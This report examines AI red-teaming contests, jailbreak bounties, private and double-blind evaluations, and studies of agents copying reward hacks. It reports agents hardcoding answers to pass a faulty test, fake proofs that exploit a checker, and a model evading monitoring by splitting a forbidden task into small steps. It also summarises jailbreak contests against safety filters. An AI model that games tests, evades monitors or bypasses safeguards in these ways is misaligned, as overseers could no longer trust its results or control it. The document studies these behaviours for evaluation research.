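From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its Constitutional Classifiers, an early version of the jailbreak filters discussed in the previous section. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that could get detailed answers to all eight questions. It offered no money until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and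 $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The filters held for five days, and then four entrants passed all eight levels. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic posted that somebody had passed every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the end, Anthropic had accepted one jailbreak as universal. It called another borderline, partly because that one needed substantial changes for some questions, and ruled that the other two didn't qualify. It still paid the four entrants a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised.

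The extra payments were a good way to treat people whose cases were close, but they don't settle how many times the defence failed. It failed once by Anthropic's ruling, twice if the borderline jailbreak counts, and four times if getting all the answers is enough. Willison had objected to the goal of an earlier private bounty, in which 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic partly addressed this objection in the public demo by publishing how many people passed each level.

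The demo had technical faults too. On the first day, VentureBeat reported a bug in the interface that let people, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance without jailbreaking anything. A screenshot of a completed level was therefore poor evidence of a successful attack. The automatic grader also returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. It also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

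Outsiders can't repeat that grading. The grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, so anyone checking the results would need a model that would explain chemical weapons. The number of participants is also a little unclear, because Anthropic gives 339 both as the number of people who tried and as the number who passed the first question. It may have left out people who didn't pass any questions.

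If Anthropic had released the attacks, other researchers could have judged the borderline case themselves. Participants also had a reasonable claim to see the results of their work. They spent about 3,700 hours on the demo, initially for no pay, and Anthropic intended to use what it learned to improve its product. But Anthropic kept the filters unchanged during the demo, so the attacks it collected worked on the current version. Releasing the prompts later, without the chemical answers, would have reduced the risk, although some prompts might still have worked on other companies' models.

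### Gray Swan's 30 days

Gray Swan's AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, held in spring 2025, was much larger. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Prizes totaled $171,800.

Human judges couldn't have kept up, so AI judges gave instant verdicts. Contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, an attack that won on appeal kept its original submission time, so an AI judge's mistake couldn't deprive anyone of a prize for being first. These rules were more generous than those of GSMA's event, in which three randomly chosen judges vote and their decision is final. But Gray Swan's contestants had to keep their attacks private during the contest,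 which made it hard to compare decisions and notice inconsistent ones.

The ban on sharing attacks resembled a disclosure deadline, but it ended 30 days after the contest whether or not anyone had fixed anything. It probably did more to stop contestants from copying one another than to protect the models. When the researchers later tested a selection of the attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten tries. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest.

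That selection, a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, was the part Gray Swan wanted to protect. The researchers planned to keep it behind a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting. But the contest rules let contestants publish their own attacks from early May, so the benchmark stays private only as long as contestants don't post the attacks in it.

Without the logs, readers also have trouble interpreting the published figures. If 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, the success rate was about 3.4%, but the paper's overall rate is 12.7%. The researchers calculated that rate per user session, not per attempt. This may explain the difference, since one session can contain many attempts, but readers can't confirm it from the totals.

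### Different data for different people

Gray Swan was more careful about who received material from its late 2025 contest. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The public can download the test software and 95 of the successful attacks. Each AI company that took part received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, received everything. Gray Swan will also run its full benchmark of 2,679 attacks on request, so a developer can learn how often its model fails without seeing the attacks.

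The 95 public attacks all beat Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and failed against every closed model that Dziemian and colleagues tried. The researchers chose them for that failure, which makes them fairly safe to publish but nearly useless for checking how the closed models rank. They are more useful to people who build on open-weight models, but also more dangerous to them, because a model's developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

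Companies also receive incomplete information. Only Anthropic and the governments receive the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which were the ones most likely to work on other models. Another company's model may be vulnerable to most of those 44 attacks, but that company can get only a failure rate. Companies understandably don't want rivals to hold attacks on their products, but the arrangement is almost the opposite of the software practice of warning every affected maker.

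CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests. A government body with all the records could also recalculate the ranking, which would be useful because Anthropic proposed the contest and its models ranked as the most resistant. There is no sign of favouritism, and contestants saw the models under random names. However, CAISI and the UK institute helped to write the paper, along with employees of several of the companies, so a check by either agency would not be fully independent.

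An organiser who runs a contest often, with new scenarios and the latest models in each round, can publish attacks from earlier rounds with less damage to later scores, though the attacks may still work on products. Dziemian and colleagues intended each round of this contest to be updated in this way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated the contest five times by August 2026.

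The timing of publication matters more when contestants attack products as customers use them. For the 2025 contest, Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally run, so an attack that won there might fail in practice. The Beam report also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on the production versions of AI agents. There is a much better reason to delay publishing those attacks, because a successful one could work on real users the same day.

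### Public write-ups for gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models and offered $500,000 in a contest to find new flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest, hosted by Kaggle, drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to the research centre MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

Teams could report up to five flaws, according to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a third-party listing of the contest. Each flaw needed a report that others could reproduce, and teams also had to submit a Kaggle write-up and data files of their findings. One winner, Holistic AI, linked to its submission in a press release. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, another participant, ndurner, linked to a rival team's write-up and described a closing workshop where the winners presented their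 work.

Publishing a successful attack on an open model lets outsiders check the claim in a way that a summary can't. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the model and run the attack, and they will still be able to do so in five years. An attack on a closed model may become impossible to check once the company updates or retires the model.

Secrecy would also have offered less protection for gpt-oss-20b, because an attacker can practise on a private copy for months without OpenAI noticing, and OpenAI can't repair the copies that people already have. The remaining danger is that the published attacks could also work on OpenAI's closed models. Attacks that beat weak models rarely work on strong ones, and none of the attacks that beat Qwen in the late 2025 contest worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same company tend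 to share weaknesses, so the risk to OpenAI's products may be higher than the Qwen result suggests.

Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the contest rewarded flaws nobody had identified before. Public write-ups also help with this, because contestants and judges need a record of known flaws.

### Bounties that forbid participants to speak

OpenAI took the opposite approach with biology. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* repeated these terms in April 2026 with five questions. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA.

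There is good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, because a winning entry would contain answers that could help somebody make a biological weapon and a method for getting more. It is much harder to see why participants' communications with OpenAI need the same protection. If a participant thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a report, the NDA stops them from publishing the exchange, even with every dangerous detail removed. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises another of OpenAI's bounties because nobody outside the company can see which reports it accepts, or why.

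The July announcement also doesn't say whether anyone had won the earlier reward. A company might double its offer because nobody has succeeded, or because somebody has and it wants to find the next flaw quickly. The two explanations would mean very different things for the model's safety, and an outsider can't tell which is true.

Anthropic's demo shows that a company can publish more than this on an equally dangerous subject. The demo dealt with chemical weapons, but Anthropic still reported details that would not help anyone build one: how much time people spent, how many passed each level, how often the grader failed, who won and, in general terms, why it rejected two claims of a universal jailbreak.

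### Protection for people outside these programmes

Many independent researchers test products outside any bounty, under ordinary terms of service that often forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. They risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. They have asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They also want a way to report a finding to every developer it affects. An NDA with one company can stop a bounty participant from telling a second company that its model has the same flaw.

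Developers reply that they can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal posing as one. That justifies checking people before giving them special access. Developers also argue that every extra person who knows about an attack makes a leak more likely. That is a reason to limit who receives a working prompt, but it doesn't justify leaving another developer unaware that its users are at risk. Whoever found the attack, or a trusted intermediary such as CAISI, could tell that developer privately.

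Researchers who have signed no agreement can post their attacks publicly. In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic denied that the examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The US government later restricted access to the model over what the article calls a narrow jailbreak concern, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users while it complied. It is unclear whether that concern was about Pliny's attack or a different one.

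Anyone could examine the posted examples, but people disagreed about whether they counted as successful attacks. Anthropic's 2025 demo had at least set eight questions and defined success in advance, which left only the borderline cases to argue about.

Attackers need less skill once somebody has posted an attack that works. This weakens the argument of Matthias Urlichs, who commented on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the bypass didn't mean much because the vast majority of users lack Pliny's skill and experience.

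## Private test sets and the people who hold them

Anyone could examine the attacks Pliny posted, even though people disagreed about what they showed. With a private test, readers see only a score, and they have to trust whoever holds the test items. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the items, but several things can go wrong on the keeper's side:

- The keeper gives a company access to the items, or takes its money, without telling readers.
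- The items leak during testing, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question in full.
- Some items contain mistakes, and the people who could spot them never see them.
- The keeper, or a company it tests, publishes only the scores it likes, as some companies did with Chatbot Arena.

An honest keeper can name its funders and publish every score. Leaks and mistakes are harder to deal with because the keeper may not know about them.

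### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished maths problems from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email.

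On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support. According to a complaint posted on LessWrong, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement, and neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, had said publicly whether OpenAI could see the problems.

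Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has all of the problems and their solutions except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 launch.

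Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the LessWrong post that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder, and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Besiroglu blamed the contract for the secrecy. But as Epoch AI later acknowledged, the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and many of them were not told.

A company that promises not to train on a test's problems can still benefit from having them. Commenters pointed out that it can test many small models on the problems and keep whichever design changes raise the score, which tunes its methods to the test without training any model on it. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and nobody has shown otherwise. But its rivals didn't have that option, so the test was less fair than it looked.

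Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks can reveal only a large gap between scores. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, chance alone could easily move its score on the other 50 by 6 points in either direction. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points to give clear evidence that something is wrong, so a model whose real ability was 17% would usually pass this check. OpenAI also has the statements of the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. That would take deliberate cheating, though, whereas a file of solutions can get into training data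 by accident.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work. Its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now states that OpenAI supports the project, and its *Support us* page lists donations with dates and amounts, including $70,000 from the funder Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath. Readers can now judge Epoch AI's interests much better, but they still can't see what OpenAI does with the problems.

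### Errors that outsiders couldn't find

FrontierMath also had a fault unrelated to its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it thought most of the flags were correct. A corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set.

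If the official answers to a third of the problems were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 67%. Companies and journalists had been using this test to compare models for a year and a half.

A small outside check would probably have revealed the errors sooner. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, the chance that ten problems picked at random would all be sound is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The checkers might have missed some errors because the problems are hard. They would have needed to see only about 3% of the test, and they could have signed the same agreements as the people who wrote it.

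### Private questions with a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose hiding a test's content but publishing its design as a compromise. They support hiding the content partly with an early result in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones. The older problems had probably been in its training data.

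| Part of the test | Public or private? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and prompts | Private, and regularly replaced | Developers may train on anything they can see |
| Answer keys | Private | A model could memorise them |
| The ability the test should measure | Public | Readers can object if a test of "general intelligence" is mostly about coding |
| Evidence that it measures this ability | Public | Outsiders can look for bias and unreliable scores |
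| Rules for turning answers into scores | Unclear | Secrecy makes them harder to exploit, but readers need them to interpret a score |

The last row is unclear because the paper defines scoring rules as content and criticises Chatbot Arena for using a formula that everyone knows, but also asks for public scoring criteria. For safety tests, publishing the criteria seems better, because a 5% failure rate means little to a reader who doesn't know what counts as a failure.

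Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American university entrance test, as a model. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues admit that AI tests are harder to protect, because a company's server can keep a perfect copy of the questions, while a student forgets most of them. Safety tests also rarely have an outcome as good as university grades to compare their scores with, so their "public design" may contain much less evidence.

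The proposal is hard to apply when somebody disputes a particular item. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 hidden prompts. One is a question about how to store swimming pool chemicals, and a model fails it for listing the ones that produce poisonous gas when mixed. The developer says this is ordinary safety advice. Under the published design, an answer fails if it gives "practical help with making a dangerous substance". A reader who agrees with that rule still can't tell whether this answer broke it.

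Someone other than the keeper and the developer has to read the exchange. The keeper could show it to an independent panel, which readers would then have to trust. Alternatively, the keeper could remove the prompt from the test, publish it and replace it with a new one. Twenty such disputes would use up only 2% of the test. To prove that it hadn't swapped the prompt for a more convincing one, the keeper could publish a digital fingerprint of every item in advance. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the item's text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it changes if anyone alters the text.

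Publishing the item is a good option if it concerns pool chemicals. It is a bad option if the item concerns nerve agents, and in that case the panel is probably the best one available.

### Designing tests for developers who adapt

Secret questions don't help much if a developer knows which subjects the test covers and ignores everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer:

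1. The evaluator knows some of the tasks that matter to society. It announces how it will choose tasks and calculate scores.
2. The developer, who may know of other tasks, builds the model that it expects to score best.
3. The evaluator picks the tasks, at random if it said it would, and publishes the score.

The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter, including ones the evaluator has never thought of. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that no fixed, incomplete list can guarantee the best model for society.

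Suppose a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests in English, French and Hausa, all equally important, but the evaluator has tests only in English and French. If the evaluator discloses this, the developer can ignore Hausa. If it keeps secret which languages it can test and announces that it will test one at random, a developer who thinks Hausa might come up will prepare for all three, so the chatbot's behaviour also improves in the language the evaluator can't test.

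This works because the developer overestimates the evaluator. How well it works depends on the developer's beliefs, and the main theorem puts a limit on the loss:

loss ≤ 4 × *B* × *D*

*B* is the largest possible gap between two models' performance on any one task. *D* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the true importance of the tasks. If the developer expects English and French with a probability of 40% each and Hausa with 20%, *D* is 0.13 and the loss is at most 0.53*B*. But the loss can never exceed *B*, so the theorem adds nothing to that limit once *D* reaches 0.25, and it is better evidence that secrecy can help than of how much it helps.

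The advantage also shrinks over time. A score based on one task is very noisy, so a practical test needs more tasks, and the developer learns what to expect from each one the evaluator reveals. Even if the developer starts with ideal beliefs, the paper's limit on the loss grows to 4*Bm* ÷ (*m* + *N*) after the evaluator has revealed *m* tasks, where *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed in each round, this limit is useless by the 14th round.

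The evaluator can recover by finding and filling the gaps in its list of tasks. In simulations based on a well-known language-model benchmark, results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the list slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default. But updating quickly is expensive, and they note that HELM, a large public benchmark from Stanford, added only about 20 component tests in five years.

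The model assumes a rational developer who cares only about its score, and an evaluator who wants what society wants. The second assumption leaves out a risk of secrecy, since a dishonest evaluator could use the secret list to favour a friend.

The hybrid proposal also creates a conflict between informing users about a test's coverage and keeping developers guessing. If a test covers only English and French, an evaluator who says so lets the developer ignore Hausa. If the evaluator describes the coverage vaguely to keep the developer guessing, a hospital in northern Nigeria may believe that somebody has checked the chatbot in Hausa. For a safety test, misleading the hospital seems the worse outcome.

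### Keeping secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem" between evaluators and the developers of closed models, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need access to a model's weights, which are very expensive to produce. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is behaving properly, but watching the evaluator's work could reveal the test.

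Evaluators usually test a closed model through the developer's servers. Some developers promise not to store the test questions, but evaluators can't easily verify this. ARC Prize therefore tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept its fully private set away from OpenAI's servers.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider the view that developers should know how an evaluator works. Anthropic once said it could have helped an outside team test its model better if it had known more about the team's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give the evaluator more information about the model instead, and that keeping the evaluator independent may be worth some repeated work.

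In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of its small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by two organisations, in which neither side was supposed to see the other's secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons's reserve, which no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

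The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Its chip contains a secret key from the manufacturer. The enclave uses this to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals* sets out the procedure:

1. The two sides agree to work together. The developer prepares its model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts.
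2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the right software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
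6. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side then approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and gives the results to whichever side, or sides, they chose beforehand.

With the sixth step, an evaluator doesn't need to understand a developer's secret code to know that it can't leak the prompts.

However, the fingerprint proves only which software is running, so somebody still has to establish that the software is safe. The pilot fell short of its own design here. Gemini relied on Google code that would have been too much work to replace, and not all of that code could go through the sixth step. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, which would be the best way to confirm what is in it. And Google's own service signed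 and verified the report on the enclave's software, so part of the proof depended on AVERI trusting the company it was testing.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is a little too strong, because Google could have seen them, though probably only by deliberately tampering with its own systems. An ordinary server can record prompts just because somebody forgot to change a setting. The double-blind setup is still a large improvement, since accidents probably cause more leaks than sabotage does.

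None of the seven steps checks that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. The *AViD Workshop 2026* page describes research on letting users confirm that a running model is the one outsiders tested. According to the page, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype of a related technique.

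The arrangement protects the two sides from each other but does little for the public. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI decrypted and graded the responses in its own test, gave Google a confidential report, and published no safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts credits for using AI models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. If some of AVERI's prompts were faulty, the enclave hid the faults too. Google wasn't allowed to see the exchange, so it couldn't use it to dispute a bad grade.

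*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar system that would also publish signed results in a public registry, so readers could confirm that a score came from a particular test. But the registry would stop developers from hiding bad scores only if it recorded each test before it ran.

The extra computing is probably not the main obstacle. *Double Blind Evals* puts it at under 5%, based on earlier measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA, and reports that legal agreements and code review were more of a burden. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five public questions. The pilot protected real secrets, but its model was small enough to fit on a single chip.

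### What evaluators should tell readers

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default. It says evaluators should explain why they ran a test, what they measured and how, which version of the model they used, how uncertain the result is, and what relationship they have with the developer. To illustrate uncertainty, it says that a model with 83 correct answers out of 100 has a plausible range of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better.

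The same guidance advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, details that would help attackers, and enough of the test set to prevent contamination. According to the guidance, the withheld share has to be large because developers can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. It also suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers who need to fix their models. Sharing details with developers is difficult because a developer who learns enough to fix a flaw may also learn the test item that exposed it.

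OpenAI's advice concentrates more on how a test can mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks reports to state:

- the claim they support, such as how capable a model is or how well its safeguards work
- what the tasks involve
- the exact system tested, including its tools
- how much time, money and computing it could use
- how the evaluators tried to get the best performance out of it
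- how they checked for cheating, contamination, refusals and faulty tasks

A model's test result can change a lot depending on how successes are counted and how much computing power the model gets. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. OpenAI says METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that involved cheating. When the UK AI Security Institute gave a model ten times as much computing power, its performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by up to 59%.

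OpenAI's list doesn't include who paid for the test or who owns it, but under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. A report on o3's FrontierMath score could have included everything on OpenAI's list and still omitted that OpenAI owned the problems.

Even a detailed public report can leave out something that would change a careful reader's mind. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring caught 95 of 100 test cases in which a model tried to do something forbidden, but doesn't describe the five failures because the details could help somebody evade the monitoring. An outside reviewer who is allowed to read all 100 cases finds that the model split the forbidden task into small steps in all five missed cases and in none of the others. The 95% figure is correct, but the monitoring failed every time the model used this method.

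This is only one case, and the missing examples didn't change METR's overall conclusion. But anyone who had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help somebody evade it. By showing them to METR, Anthropic let an outsider correct the impression without making the examples public. The public has to rely on METR's account of what they showed, which is better than relying on Anthropic's.

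### The case for public tests

Some researchers think test items should be public even if models train on them. In Truong and colleagues' summary, these researchers argue that hidden items can conceal bias and that secrecy favours whoever has special access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. FrontierMath supports both complaints, since OpenAI had access that its rivals lacked and the benchmark's errors lasted for a year and a half. Because researchers could examine a model's individual answers, they discovered that the puzzles about Emily the wolf partly measured which animals the model tended to name.

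Public items also let people do useful work on a test even if its keeper would never invite them. If a safety test is public, a student who suspects that it mishandles Hausa can check it in an afternoon instead of having to persuade the keeper to look.

Epoch AI has since built a test that needs no secret answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 maths problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. Each is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Anyone can read the problems, and there was no answer key to leak or get wrong. Models get one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

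But such problems can quickly stop being useful as tests. Epoch AI records solutions found elsewhere, because later models may train on them. In October 2026, the month after the test's launch, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems at once.

Few safety questions are as easy for a computer to check as a proof. It can confirm much less reliably, for example, that an answer about pool chemicals is harmless. Contests like SaTML's come closer, because the organisers only have to check whether an attacker has the right six characters, and they can generate new secrets whenever they need them.

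## What changes when AI models read the debate

New secrets don't erase what people have already written about a contest, and AI models now read that writing too. A competing agent may study a forum or a rival's code while it works on an entry, as the agents that copied invalid Parameter Golf entries did, and this can spread a loophole while the contest is still running. Other models are tested later, after their developers have trained them on web pages that may include an old argument about how a test works, which can make their scores misleading years later.

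### How cheating spreads among agents

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone often do so after seeing a teammate get away with it. The cheating was reward hacking, which means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with each design and analysis set down in writing beforehand. They covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked.

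Each agent received a programming problem and some visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer. If the task were to add two numbers, for example, the faulty test might require 2 + 2 to give 5. An agent could pass that test only by writing something like "if the inputs are 2 and 2, return 5", which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

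Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even with an empty record, and so no example to follow, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. The agents seem to have treated a description of the grading as permission, and a contest's rules page contains many such descriptions.

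Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, which cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. The first result supports this better than the second, because 34% is far below 94%. Still, 34% is also far above the 4% of agents that cheated after seeing only honest work, probably because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that no correct program can pass.

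Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to the second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. It did carry over in a different experiment, where agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

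The effect of a warning depended heavily on when it appeared, and also on where. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect on copying.

### Whether agents in a contest would do the same

If a contest leaves rejected entries online, agents looking for ideas can also find a working method there. But Vaid's percentages probably don't apply here, because the settings differ in several ways.

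Some of the differences should make copying less common in a contest. An honest contest entry still gets a score and can improve, whereas Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass. Contest organisers can also repair a faulty scorer, whereas Vaid's faulty test kept passing cheats that had been rejected. After AIcrowd corrected its arithmetic counter, teams gained nothing by copying the packed multiplications. Contest rulings also often give reasons, which makes them more like Vaid's warnings than like a bare "rejected" label.

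However, an agent has less reason to avoid a loophole, which the rules fail to prohibit, than the cheat that Vaid's instructions clearly prohibited. It is also unclear how much contestants would restrain their agents. A contestant might read a ruling and tell an agent to stop, or might never look at what the agent copied.

Google DeepMind has studied a case of cheating that nobody planted. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a hole in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, messaged their peers and filed complaints. Vaid notes that these agents had no tools to stop the spread. A contestant who reports a loophole on a forum can't stop it from spreading either, and has to wait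 for the organisers.

Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning agents before then. Labelling unchecked scores as unverified, as Parameter Golf's organisers could have done, may therefore help with agents as well as people. Deleting rejected cheats would be more drastic. Vaid lists it as a question for future research, so there is no direct evidence yet that it works. It would also remove the explanations that human contestants learn from.

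### How much models differ

About 80% of Vaid's agents used one model, and other models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

Gray Swan's figures from December 2026 vary even more. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an organiser who knows only which company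 made an entrant's model can infer little about how often it cheats.

Gray Swan counts more than exploiting a scorer as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the test's 25 scenarios, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether the same agent would copy a loophole from a forum.

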